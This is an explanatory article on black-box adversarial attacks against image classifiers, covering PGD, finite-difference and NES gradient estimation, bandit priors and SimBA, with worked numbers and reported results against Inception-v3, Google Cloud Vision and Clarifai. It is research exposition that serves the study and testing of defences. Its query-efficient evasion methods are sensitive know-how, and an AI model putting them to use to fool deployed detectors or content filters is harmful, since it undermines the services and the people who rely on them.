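# Black-box attacks on image classifiers, and gradient-free image search with neurons and human raters

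## What is a black-box attack on an image classifier, and why can it often not use gradients?

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns a label for it, such as "cat" or "stop sign". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants (the weights) come from training on labelled pictures. According to the guide to attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards institute, two groups of researchers independently published methods in 2013 for altering an input slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. The altered input is usually called an adversarial example. Royer (2026), in *Revisiting derivative-free optimization algorithms in the context of black-box adversarial attacks*, gives a typical one, a picture that a person still sees as a hog but that a common type of network labels, with high confidence,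 as an airliner.

A black-box attack is a search for an adversarial example by someone who can see, at most, the classifier's outputs. In a white-box attack, the searcher also has the weights and can usually use them to compute the gradient, which measures how the classifier's error changes when each pixel changes slightly. Standard attacks use the gradient to decide how to change the image at each step. Without it, the attacker has to find another way to choose those changes.

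### Scores, loss and the size of a change

To a computer, a picture is a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of photographs in ten classes, has colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a picture is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, each between 0 and 255 (many papers divide them by 255 to get values between 0 and 1). A classifier is a function that takes this list and returns one score per class, and the label is the class with the highest score.

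Suppose a classifier knows only three classes and gives a picture the raw scores 3 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "truck". Raw scores of this kind go by the name of logits. To turn them into probabilities, the program raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, which here gives about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The loss then measures how badly these probabilities fit the true label *y*. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of the true class:

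$$L(x, y) = -\log \frac{e^{h(x)_y}}{\sum_c e^{h(x)_c}}$$

where $h(x)_c$ is the raw score of class *c* for picture *x*. For a cat with probability 0.84 the loss is 0.17. If the probability of "cat" fell to 0.20, the loss would be 1.61. Training keeps the pictures fixed and adjusts the weights to bring the loss down, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the picture to drive the loss up.

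An attack is only meaningful if the adjustment is small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) observe in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than half of its range can turn any picture into a uniform grey, which no classifier could label correctly. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget, the largest change they allow, and usually measure it with one of two norms. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

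These norms can rank the same two changes in opposite orders. If an attacker shifts each of the 3,072 numbers by 8 steps out of 255, the L-infinity size is 8 and the L2 size is about 443. If the attacker instead shifts only one number, by 200, both sizes are 200. Both norms only roughly approximate what a person would notice. An L-infinity budget of 8 steps, or 0.031 on the scale from 0 to 1, is a common choice for CIFAR-10, and Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, treat two pictures that differ so little as visually identical. That assumption is not safe at larger budgets. Mądry and colleagues tested a digit classifier with L2 changes that they said could confuse a person too.

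An attack can also be untargeted, where any wrong label counts as success, or targeted, where the classifier must give a particular wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand. Targeted attacks are harder, and often more informative when there are many classes. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, has so many similar classes that an untargeted attack may only get a German shepherd labelled as a Doberman, an example given by Athalye and colleagues.

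### An attack with gradients

The gradient of the loss has one entry per number in the picture. If the entry for some red value is 0.004, raising that value by one step raises the loss by about 0.004. If the entry is negative, lowering the value raises the loss. A program can compute all 3,072 entries at once by working backwards from the loss through the layers of the network, a procedure called backpropagation. This takes an amount of computation of the same order as running the classifier once.

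The simplest way to use the gradient is to change every number by the full budget, up or down according to the sign of its entry. This is the Fast Gradient Sign Method, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. It takes a single step, and researchers later found that it understates how vulnerable a network is in the worst case, as *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) recounts. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes several smaller steps and computes a fresh gradient before each one:

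$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $x^t$ is the picture after *t* steps, $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient, and α is the step size. The symbol Π stands for projection: wherever a number has strayed outside the budget, the program moves it back to the nearest allowed value. (The name says "descent" although the attack climbs. For a targeted attack, the attacker puts the target label in place of *y* and subtracts the step, so that the loss for the target goes down.)

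For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8, a step size of 2 and seven steps. Suppose three of the 3,072 numbers in a picture are 120, 64 and 200, and their gradient entries are 0.004, −0.0007 and 0.00002. PGD uses only the signs of these entries, so after one step the values are 122, 62 and 202. The budget keeps the first number between 112 and 128. If its gradient entry stays positive, it reaches 128 on the fourth step; the fifth would take it to 130, and the projection puts it back at 128. Seven steps of 2 add up to 14, more than the budget of 8, so a number can reach the edge of its range and still move back if its gradient entry changes sign.

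An attacker who knows the signs of the gradient can raise the loss far more than one who guesses them. Suppose that every gradient entry has the same modest size, 0.0005, and that the loss changes linearly over so short a distance, which is only roughly true of real networks. One PGD step, which changes every number by 2, then raises the loss by 2 × 0.0005 × 3,072, or about 3.1. For the cat above, which starts with a loss of 0.17, this would cut the probability of "cat" from 84% to about 4%. If an attacker without the gradient also changes every number by 2 but chooses the 3,072 signs by tossing a coin, most of the effects cancel, and the loss typically moves by about 0.06, as likely down as up.

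The effect is also large in real networks. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits, and one fast gradient step, with a budget of 0.3 on the scale from 0 to 1, cut its accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%. They also trained a network for CIFAR-10 on adversarial examples so that it would resist them, which is called adversarial training. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean pictures, 56.1% against the single-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. They conjectured that no other attack using gradients would do much better than PGD, because the final losses were close together when they started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five pictures. This isn't a proof, since there could be rare points with much higher loss that no run found. PGD has become the standard attack for testing defences, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision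 in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

### Why the gradient may be missing

Attackers often lack gradients because someone has blocked access to them. In other cases no useful gradient exists, even for the classifier's developers.

A simple example of a black-box classifier is one that runs on a company's servers. Customers send pictures through an interface and get predictions back, but they have no access to the weights. Each exchange of one picture for one response is a query. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) point out in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* that even an attacker who receives the probability of every class cannot work out the gradient analytically, because the calculation requires the weights. An attacker who knows the network's architecture but not its parameters still cannot run backpropagation on it. NIST uses the term "gray-box" for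 attackers with this kind of partial knowledge.

Queries can also cost money. In 2018 the company Clarifai sold a detector for images unsuitable for the workplace, and after the first 2,500 predictions it charged at least $2.40 per thousand. Ilyas and colleagues calculated that an attack with a million queries would cost about $2,400 at that price. Services may also limit how fast a customer can send queries, and an attacker may want to send few to avoid suspicion.

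When a classifier runs on a phone, the user holds the hardware. In *TensorShield*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025) note that an attacker can recover such a model's weights with little effort, for instance by copying the device's memory. Developers can prevent this by running the model inside a secure enclave, such as ARM's TrustZone, which is a part of the processor whose memory other programs cannot read. Sun and colleagues aim to reduce a white-box attacker to a black-box attacker who sees only labels. Their main concern is the theft of the model and of facts about its training data, though they mention that a thief could use a stolen copy to construct adversarial examples. Enclaves have little memory and slow the model down, so their system shields only the most critical parts of the network. In their tests, it ran up to 25 times faster than designs that shield every layer, with nearly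 the same protection. *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning with Trusted Execution Environments* (2023) applies a similar idea to federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model and each keeps a copy. It considers a participant who probes its own copy for adversarial examples, and places some layers in an enclave so that the participant can run the model without seeing the gradient values.

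Researchers make different assumptions about how much an attacker can still learn from a shielded model. *No Privacy Left Outside* (2023) looked at eight important tasks for on-device models and judged it realistic that the user gets only a label. Like Sun and colleagues, it also assumes that the attacker's queries number at most about 1% of the size of the training set. *SoK* (2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks by Suya, Suri and colleagues, treats the enclave as the clearest example of unlimited queries and suggests that an enclave may return the scores of all classes. Its assumption about the number of queries seems safer for a defender, because hiding the weights does not stop a phone's owner from running the model all night.

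The system's output can also be too limited to provide a useful gradient. If the interface reports only "cat", a small change to the picture that lowers the probability of "cat" from 0.84 to 0.83 leaves the answer unchanged. The slope of this output is zero almost everywhere and undefined where the label switches. Lists of top scores reveal more but still leave gaps. If a service reports only the five most likely classes for the hog, and the attacker wants "airliner", the attacker cannot see the score for "airliner" until it enters the top five.

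Parts of the system may also have no usable derivative. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini argue in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that most research on black-box attacks has considered only the neural network, while a deployed system first crops, resizes, rounds or compresses the picture. They write the whole system as $S = f \circ t$, the classifier *f* applied to the output of a preprocessor *t*. Cropping and resizing are smooth, although changing a pixel that the crop removes has no effect. Rounding is not smooth, because a tiny change to the input usually has no effect and occasionally makes the output jump. For example, 121.6 and 122.3 both become 122. JPEG compression includes a similar rounding step. Preprocessing also hinders black-box attacks. In the paper's experiments, one preprocessor in front of the classifier made leading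 query-based attacks up to seven times less effective, though an attacker who knows which preprocessor is in use can do much better.

Some systems rely partly on people, so an attacker cannot run backpropagation through the whole system. NIST describes a commercial detector of phishing pages that combined several models and passed uncertain cases to human analysts. Among 4,600 images that the detector had marked as uncertain, researchers identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had apparently made these by cropping, masking or blurring images, without using optimisation.

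A defence may also make gradients useless, even to an attacker who has all the model's weights, for instance by adding randomness or a step that has no derivative. Researchers call this gradient masking. The adversarial examples still exist, so an attack that doesn't use gradients sometimes succeeds where PGD fails.

### Levels of access

What the attacker can still use depends on why gradients are unavailable, and the assumptions behind the term "black-box" may differ greatly between papers. In their survey, which covers 2014 to 2023, Suya and colleagues sort attacks by whether the attacker can send queries before submitting the final picture and, if so, how much information each response contains. (They also consider how much data the attacker has and how closely it resembles the target's training data, which matters mainly to attackers who train their own model.) The table lists the four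 resulting levels from least access to most.

| Level of access | What the attacker sees | Example | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| No queries | Nothing before the final attempt | Someone writing malware to get past a victim's detector, with no way to test against it | Suya and colleagues |
| Label only | The predicted label | A face-recognition tool that reports "match" or "no match" | Suya and colleagues |
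| Top-k scores | Scores for the *k* highest classes | Google's Cloud Vision service, as of 2018 | Ilyas and colleagues |
| All scores | A score for every class | Clarifai's detector of unsuitable images, as of 2018, which had only two classes | Ilyas and colleagues |

An attacker who cannot query the target has to prepare the picture on a surrogate model, which the attacker owns and can differentiate, and hope that the picture also fools the target. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) calls this a transfer-based attack. An attacker who can send queries can use each response to choose the next picture. The attack is score-based if the responses contain scores, and label-only if they contain only a label. Many papers call label-only attacks "decision-based" or "hard-label". *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* introduced an early example, the Boundary Attack,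 and tested it against two of Clarifai's models.

Real services do not always fit into one row. Google Photos, as Ilyas and colleagues described it, attached several labels to a picture in order of likelihood but gave no scores, which is more information than a single label and less than a list of top scores. Google's Cloud Vision returned scores that did not add up to one, so an attacker could compare them but could not read them as probabilities. Even a single score (*k* = 1) is useful to an attacker, because it shows how the confidence in the winning label changes, which a label alone does not.

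Researchers have studied some of these levels more than others. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) focuses on score-based attacks because they are generally stronger than label-only attacks and harder to defend against. The survey lists many attacks of both kinds, but Suya and colleagues found only one designed for top-k scores, even though they consider access to top-k scores the most likely situation for someone attacking a commercial service.

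### The general problem

With the particulars of each level removed, the same mathematical problem remains:

$$\text{maximise } f(x) \quad \text{when only the value } f(x) \text{ can be observed}$$

In a score-based attack, *f* can be the loss for the true label or, in a targeted attack, the probability of the label the attacker wants. In a label-only attack, *f* is cruder, with a value of 1 if the classifier mislabels the picture and 0 if it does not. The budget requires *x* to stay within a set distance of the original picture. The attacker has both pictures and can measure this distance without querying the classifier.

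Mathematicians have studied such problems for decades in a field called derivative-free optimisation. Royer describes the field by two assumptions: the algorithm has no derivatives to work with, and each evaluation of *f* takes substantial time or other resources, so a good method needs few evaluations. These assumptions can hold even when *f* is not a neural network. For example, *f* may be the rate at which a neuron in an animal's brain fires while the animal looks at picture *x*, or a person's judgement of the picture, such as a rating or a choice between two images.

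## How can a gradient be estimated from queries alone, and what does it cost?

Anyone who can evaluate a function at two nearby points can work out its slope between them. An attacker who sees a classifier's scores can compute the loss from them, and can therefore measure how the loss responds to any single number in the picture. The attacker raises the number a little and queries, lowers it a little and queries again, and divides the difference in loss by the distance between the two settings:

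$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

Here $e_i$ is a change to the *i*-th number alone, and *h* is the size of the change. Suppose raising one red value in the cat picture by one step gives a loss of 0.174, and lowering it by one step gives 0.166. The estimated gradient entry, called a finite difference, is then (0.174 − 0.166) / 2 = 0.004 per step. Once the attacker has an estimate for every number in the picture, PGD works as it does in a white-box attack.

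Estimating a gradient this way takes many queries. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet classifiers, has 150,528 numbers, so one two-sided gradient takes 301,056 queries. At Clarifai's 2018 price, that would cost about $720, and seven steps of PGD would cost about $5,000. A one-sided version, which compares each altered picture with the original, needs only 150,529 queries but is less accurate for the same *h*.

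### ZOO

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) made finite differences practical on a large network with *ZOO*, short for zeroth-order optimisation, a kind of derivative-free optimisation. The largest network they attacked was Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier whose input has 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 numbers. Estimating the full gradient with two-sided differences would take two queries per number, or 536,406 in total.

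ZOO doesn't wait for the full gradient. At each iteration the program picks 128 numbers at random, estimates the slope for each with two queries, and changes those 128 numbers straight away. An iteration therefore costs 256 queries. (The method is called coordinate descent, because each number in the picture is one coordinate of the search.)

The program can also search a smaller space by adjusting a noise pattern of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, rather than all 268,203 numbers in the picture, and enlarging the pattern to the picture's size before adding it. A pattern this coarse may not fool the classifier, so for difficult pictures Chen and colleagues started at 32 by 32 and moved to 64 by 64 and then 128 by 128 as the search went on. In the larger spaces, the program also sampled more often from regions where the noise had already changed most, which tend to lie near the main object.

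On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues got the classifier to output their chosen label in 96.8% of targeted attacks. The changes to the pictures were nearly as small as those of a strong white-box attack (an average L2 size of 0.40 against 0.38), but each attack took about four minutes, while the white-box attack took ten seconds. On Inception-v3, they ran untargeted attacks on 150 pictures in the 32 by 32 space, and 88.9% succeeded within 1,500 iterations, or 384,000 queries. The changes were about three times as large as the white-box attack's.

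They also report one targeted attack on Inception-v3, using a photograph of a bagel on which the untargeted attack had failed. The target label was "grand piano", to which the network gave a probability of 0.0006%. The attack first succeeded at iteration 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries. When they did not gradually enlarge the noise pattern, the attack did not succeed within 20,000 iterations.

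Chen and colleagues set *h* to 0.0001 on the scale from 0 to 1, but an ordinary image file stores values in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004. If an attacker had to upload such a file, rounding would erase the change, which limits how far these results carry over to real services. A larger *h* avoids the rounding problem but gives a less accurate slope.

### Random directions and the smoothed loss

Each pair of queries in ZOO gives information about only one number. The attacker can instead change all the numbers at once, in a random direction *u*, and use the difference in loss to estimate the slope along *u*. The attacker repeats this for several random directions, multiplies each direction by its slope, and averages the results. Directions in which the loss climbs steeply count heavily and directions in which it falls count negatively, so the average points roughly along the gradient.

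Ilyas and colleagues used a version of this called natural evolution strategies, or NES, in their 2018 paper on limited queries. NES replaces the loss *F* at the picture with its average over a cloud of slightly noisy copies:

$$F_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[F(x + \sigma u)\right]$$

Each entry of *u* is a random number from the standard bell curve, σ sets how widely the sampled points spread, and 𝔼 means the average over all possible *u*. This smoothed loss has a gradient even where *F* jumps, for instance because of rounding.

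To find the gradient, write θ for a noisy copy $x + \sigma u$ and $\pi(\theta \mid x)$ for the probability density of drawing it. Moving *x* does not change the loss of any particular copy θ. It only changes how likely each copy is, so the derivative falls on π:

$$\nabla_x F_\sigma(x) = \int F(\theta)\, \nabla_x \pi(\theta \mid x)\, d\theta = \mathbb{E}\left[F(\theta)\, \nabla_x \log \pi(\theta \mid x)\right] = \frac{1}{\sigma}\, \mathbb{E}\left[F(x + \sigma u)\, u\right]$$

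The second step multiplies and divides by π, which turns the integral back into an average. The third step uses the fact that, for a bell curve, the gradient of log π is $(\theta - x)/\sigma^2$, which equals $u/\sigma$. The final expression contains no derivative of *F*, so an attacker can estimate it by querying noisy copies of the image and averaging.

In practice the copies come in opposite pairs. With *m* random directions, the estimate is

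$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{2\sigma m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \left[F(x + \sigma u_i) - F(x - \sigma u_i)\right] u_i$$

Without pairs, the estimate would be extremely noisy. The cat picture from before has a loss of 0.17 and 3,072 gradient entries of 0.0005 per step. With σ = 0.001, a noisy copy typically has a loss of about 0.163 or 0.177. Each direction would get a weight of roughly 0.17 whether the loss rose or fell along it, and only the much smaller difference of 0.007 would be informative. Subtracting the opposite copy's loss removes the 0.17.

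Subtracting the loss of the unaltered picture works as well. It costs *m* + 1 queries for *m* directions instead of 2*m*. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* describes this one-sided form as widely used, and credits it to Ilyas and colleagues and to the mathematicians Yurii Nesterov and Vladimir Spokoiny. Jansen (2022), in *An Empirical Look at Gradient-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, tried to save still more by subtracting a loss left over from the previous step, which needs just one new query per direction. In his tests on small pictures of digits and clothing, this turned out not to be a workable way to reduce the total number of queries. (A close relative of NES, SPSA, usually draws random signs in place of bell-curve numbers, and researchers often use it to test defences. CMA-ES also samples a cloud of candidates, but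 it changes the cloud's shape as it goes.)

### NES against Inception-v3 and Google Cloud Vision

In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues took 1,000 random ImageNet pictures, gave each a random target class, and attacked Inception-v3 with an L-infinity budget of 0.05, about 13 levels on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. They used 50 queries (25 opposite pairs) for each gradient estimate, and used the signs of the estimate to take each PGD step. The attack reached the target class for 99.2% of the pictures, with a median of 11,550 queries, or 231 steps.

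The NES paper estimates that its attack needs 100 to 1,000 times fewer queries than earlier gradient-estimation attacks. This is consistent with the 3.9 million queries for the bagel, although the bagel was deliberately chosen as a hard case. The paper doesn't compare NES with ZOO directly, because ZOO minimises the L2 size of the change and NES works within an L-infinity budget.

In the same paper, Ilyas and colleagues attacked Google Cloud Vision, aiming to get a photograph of skiers labelled "dog". The service's list of labels for that photograph did not include "dog", so there was no score to follow, and they started from a photograph of a dog instead. Their program moved this image towards the skiing photograph by gradually reducing the allowed distance between the two, and used NES between moves to raise the score for "dog". If a move would have pushed "dog" off the list, the program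 tried a smaller one.

They first tested this method on Inception-v3, using only the top label and its probability. It succeeded for 93.6% of pictures, with a median of 49,624 queries, about four times as many as when they could see all the scores. On Google's service, they produced a picture that looked like the skiers but was labeled "Dog" with a score of 91%, followed by "Dog Like Mammal" and "Snow". The budget was 0.1, twice as large as on ImageNet. They report only one picture and no query count, so the experiment shows that the attack was possible but not how reliable it was or how many queries it needed.

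### Why accuracy falls with dimension

Fifty queries give a poor estimate of the gradient for a picture with 268,203 numbers. The usual measure of the estimate's quality is the cosine of the angle between it and the true gradient, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Let *d* be the number of numbers in the picture, and suppose the attacker measures the slope along *q* random directions, all at right angles to one another. These measurements fix the part of the gradient that lies within the *q* directions and give no information about the rest. The natural estimate is that known part, which is the projection of the gradient onto the *q* directions. Its length is the gradient's length times the cosine. The squared cosine is therefore the share of the gradient's squared length that the *q* directions capture. In a complete set of *d* directions the shares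 add up to 1, and because the directions are random, each has the same expected share, 1/*d*. So *q* of them capture

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\cos^2\right] = \frac{q}{d}$$

With 100 directions, which takes 200 queries at two per direction, the typical cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is √(100/3,072) ≈ 0.18 for a CIFAR-10 picture (an angle of about 80 degrees) and √(100/150,528) ≈ 0.026 for a 224 by 224 picture (about 88.5 degrees). The NES attack on Inception-v3 used only 25 random directions per step, for which the formula gives a cosine of about 0.01. The formula assumes that the directions are at right angles to one another, which is nearly true of random directions in so many dimensions.

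Doubling the cosine between the estimated and true gradients takes four times as many directions. A cosine of 0.5 on a 224 by 224 picture would need 37,632 directions.

*Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) treats the measurements as a system of linear equations with far more unknowns than equations, and compares NES with least squares, a classical way of solving such systems. It proves that the two give almost equally good estimates when there are far fewer queries than dimensions, and that least squares has the smallest possible error in a precise statistical sense, assuming that the attacker knows nothing about the gradient beforehand. Under these conditions, a different calculation could get little more out of the same queries than NES does.

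### Why poor estimates can still succeed

An attacker needs only a wrong label, so the loss doesn't have to reach its maximum. For the CIFAR-10 cat, an estimate with a cosine of 0.18 gets about 57% of the 3,072 signs right, under the earlier assumption that all entries have the same size. The correct signs then outnumber the wrong ones by about 450, and one PGD step raises the loss by about 0.45, compared with 3.1 for the true gradient. The smaller increase still lowers the probability of "cat" from 84% to about 54%.

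In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues computed the true gradient for 1,000 random ImageNet pictures, kept the correct sign for a random 20% of its entries, and set the remaining signs at random. A single step with a budget of 0.05 still made the classifier mislabel more than 60% of the pictures. These attacks were untargeted, and a targeted attack would presumably need more of the signs to be correct.

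Even so, 20% is a far better estimate than NES gets from 50 queries. NES makes up for this by taking many steps. Each step consists of a small movement along the gradient and a much larger movement in a useless random direction. The useless movements differ from step to step and mostly cancel, while the small movements along the gradient add up. A median run on Inception-v3 has 231 steps of 25 directions each, or 5,775 directions altogether. If the gradient stayed the same throughout, the picture's total movement would have a cosine of about √(5,775/268,203) ≈ 0.15 with it, compared with 0.01 for a single step. (This ignores the budget and the fact that PGD uses only signs, so it is a rough figure.)

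In *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013) reached a similar conclusion about how many steps such searches need. They studied convex functions of *d* variables, which are bowl-shaped and have no false minima. With true gradients, a standard method gets within ε of the minimum in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε². With two function values per step, taken along one random direction, it needs on the order of *d*/ε² steps. Earlier analyses, including Nesterov's, had guaranteed only *d*²/ε². They also proved that no method restricted to two values per step can improve on *d*/ε² by more than a constant factor on every problem of this kind.

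Going from a CIFAR-10 picture to a 224 by 224 picture multiplies *d* by 49, so by this theory it also multiplies the number of queries by 49. Measuring more directions at each step leaves the total about the same. With *m* directions per step, the number of steps falls by a factor of about *m* as long as *m* is well below *d*, but each step takes *m* times as many queries.

The theory is only a rough guide to attacks, because the loss of a neural network is not convex in the pixels and an attacker stops at the first success. This is why NES could fool Inception-v3 with a median of 11,550 queries even though *d* was 268,203.

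Duchi and colleagues also consider a searcher who gets noisy values and cannot query two points under the same noise. This searcher needs at least on the order of *d*²/ε² steps in the worst case. An undefended classifier normally returns the same scores for the same picture, so attackers can usually avoid these extra steps. Neurons and people vary from one viewing to the next, so estimating a gradient from their responses would be closer to the noisy case.

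### Saving queries with what the attacker already knows

The limits above apply when the gradient could point anywhere, but the gradients of image classifiers are more predictable. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues used two regularities in these gradients to outperform NES. They call such advance knowledge a prior.

The gradient changes slowly during an attack. Along the paths that NES took for 1,000 ImageNet pictures, the true gradients at successive steps typically had a cosine similarity of about 0.9. NES still starts each estimate from scratch, so it uses queries to recover information that it mostly had one step earlier.

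The other is that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradient entries. Ilyas and colleagues cut gradients into square tiles, replaced the entries in each tile with their average (separately for red, green and blue), and found that the result still pointed in much the same direction as the original, even for fairly large tiles. An attacker can therefore estimate one number per tile and colour. With tiles of 8 by 8 pixels, a 224 by 224 picture has 28 × 28 × 3 = 2,352 unknowns instead of 150,528, and 100 directions give a cosine of about 0.21 with the tiled gradient. If the tiled gradient has a cosine of, say, 0.5 with the true one, the estimate's cosine with the true gradient is about 0.10. That is four times the earlier 0.026, and reaching it without tiles would take 16 times as many queries. ZOO's enlarged noise patterns benefit from the same smoothness.

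To use both regularities, Ilyas and colleagues turned to bandit optimisation, a branch of mathematics named after slot machines. In a bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses an action and learns only what that action paid. In the attack, the action is a guess *v* at the direction of the gradient. At each step, the program draws a random direction *u* and makes two queries to compare the guesses $v + \delta u$ and $v - \delta u$, where δ is a small constant. It does this by moving the picture a short distance ε along each guess and looking at the loss, and then shifts *v* towards the better one. For an L2 budget the update is

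$$v \leftarrow v + \eta\, \frac{L(x + \epsilon(v + \delta u)) - L(x + \epsilon(v - \delta u))}{\delta \epsilon}\, u$$

where η controls how far the guess moves. The program then moves the picture along the current guess and keeps *v* for the next step, so that information accumulates. If *v* holds one number per tile, the program enlarges it to full size before applying it to the picture. A step costs two queries, compared with 50 in the earlier NES attack.

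They compared the methods on Inception-v3 with 10,000 ImageNet pictures, untargeted attacks, and a limit of 10,000 queries per picture.

| Method | Budget | Failure rate | Average queries, all successes | Average queries, pictures where NES succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | L-infinity | 22.2% | 1,735 | 1,735 |
| Bandit, previous steps only | L-infinity | 11.6% | 1,781 | 1,214 |
| Bandit, previous steps and tiles | L-infinity | 4.6% | 1,117 | 703 |
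| NES | L2 | 34.4% | 2,938 | 2,938 |
| Bandit, previous steps only | L2 | 30.4% | 2,690 | 2,421 |
| Bandit, previous steps and tiles | L2 | 15.5% | 1,858 | 999 |

The last column is the fairest comparison. The average over all successes makes the better methods look worse than they are, because they also succeed on harder pictures, which take more queries. On the pictures where NES succeeded, the full bandit attack used about 2.5 times fewer queries under the L-infinity budget and 2.9 times fewer under L2. It also failed 4.8 and 2.2 times less often. (The paper's running text gives somewhat larger factors, which its own table does not support.)

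Under the L2 budget, most of the saving came from the tiles. Using information from earlier steps cut the average from 2,938 queries to 2,421, and adding tiles cut it to 999. Under the L-infinity budget, the two contributed about equally. Later attacks rely on similar ideas. In his 2026 talk, Royer named randomness and the use of structure as the recurring patterns in black-box attacks, and said randomness is the key to handling large pictures.

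## How does random search find a misclassified image?

An attacker who sees scores can also search without estimating a gradient. The program makes a random change to the picture, queries the classifier, and keeps the change if the score moves toward a misclassification. Otherwise it returns to the previous picture and tries another change. This method is called random search, and *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) traces it to a 1963 paper by Rastrigin. Every query tests a picture that could itself fool the classifier, whereas NES uses its queries on noisy copies that it then discards.

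To compare two pictures, the program needs a single number for each. Many attacks use the margin loss, which is the score of the true class *y* minus the highest score among the other classes:

$$M(x) = h(x)_y - \max_{c \neq y} h(x)_c$$

The cat picture with raw scores of 3, 1 and 0 has a margin of 3 − 1 = 2. The attacker tries to lower this margin, and the label changes once it falls below zero. The probability of "cat" has no such fixed threshold. At 0.40, "cat" is still the label if the other two classes have 0.35 and 0.25, but not if they have 0.55 and 0.05.

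*Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) describes score-based attacks in general as a loop that moves to a new picture only when that picture has a lower margin. The paper's defence misleads the attack by altering the reported scores, so that a picture with a lower margin can appear to have a higher one.

### SimBA

Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019) introduced SimBA, one of the simplest such attacks, in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*. SimBA picks a random direction from a fixed list, such as one colour value of one pixel. It adds a step of size ε in that direction and queries the classifier. If the probability of the true class falls, it keeps the change. If not, it tries subtracting the step instead, and if that fails too, it leaves the image unchanged. It never picks the same direction twice.

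Take a grey picture of four pixels and a linear classifier that knows only "cat" and "dog". Suppose the margin of "cat" over "dog" is

$$M = 0.50 + 0.02\,\delta_1 - 0.03\,\delta_2 + 0\,\delta_3 + 0.04\,\delta_4$$

where $\delta_i$ is the change to pixel *i*, in steps out of 255. (With two classes, the probability of "cat" falls exactly when the margin does.) The attacker doesn't know these weights. With a step of 8 and the random order 2, 3, 1, 4, the search runs like this:

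| Query | Change tried | Margin | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pixel 2 up | 0.26 | Accept |
| 2 | Pixel 3 up | 0.26 | Reject |
| 3 | Pixel 3 down | 0.26 | Reject and drop pixel 3 |
| 4 | Pixel 1 up | 0.42 | Reject |
| 5 | Pixel 1 down | 0.10 | Accept |
| 6 | Pixel 4 up | 0.42 | Reject |
| 7 | Pixel 4 down | −0.22 | Accept; the label is now "dog" |

One-sided finite differences would find all four slopes with five queries, so SimBA saves no queries here. It saves queries on large pictures, where it can succeed after trying a small share of the directions. ImageNet pictures have 150,528 directions, and SimBA's median on them was 944 queries.

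The directions are at right angles to one another, so the squared sizes of the accepted changes add up. After *T* accepted changes, the perturbation has an L2 size of √*T* × ε. In the example this is √3 × 8, or about 13.9. Guo and colleagues used ε = 0.2 on the scale from 0 to 1, so 400 accepted changes give a size of 4. Halving ε allows four times as many accepted changes for the same L2 size.

The search was also tested with a second list of directions, each a faint wave pattern across the whole picture. Most of the waves used were broad and low-frequency. Either adding or subtracting the pattern lowered the probability of the true class for 98% of the wave directions sampled, compared with 73% for single pixels.

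Against the ResNet-50 network, the pixel version succeeded on 98.6% of 1,000 ImageNet pictures with an average of 1,665 queries, and the wave version succeeded on 97.8% with 1,283. The bandit attack succeeded on 80.5% with 5,251, and it changed the pictures more. Guo and colleagues then attacked Google Cloud Vision with 50 pictures, trying to remove each picture's top three labels. About 70% of the attacks succeeded within 5,000 queries, which cost $7.50. After one attack, the service labelled a picture of camera equipment "Weapon" and "Gun". The 50-picture test is better evidence about a real service than the single picture of skiers, although removing labels is easier than producing a chosen one.

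SimBA remains in use, and *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) calls it a strong baseline. However, it cannot undo a change that later turns out to be a poor use of the budget. When Andriushchenko and colleagues set a firm L2 limit of 5, the wave version failed on 12.7% of pictures on ResNet-50, compared with 6.8% for the bandit attack.

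### Choosing a corner of the cube

Under an L-infinity budget, each number in the picture can move up or down by ε whatever the others do. The allowed pictures therefore form a cube, with one dimension per number. If the loss is linear, with gradient entries $g_i$, then

$$L(x + \delta) = L(x) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i$$

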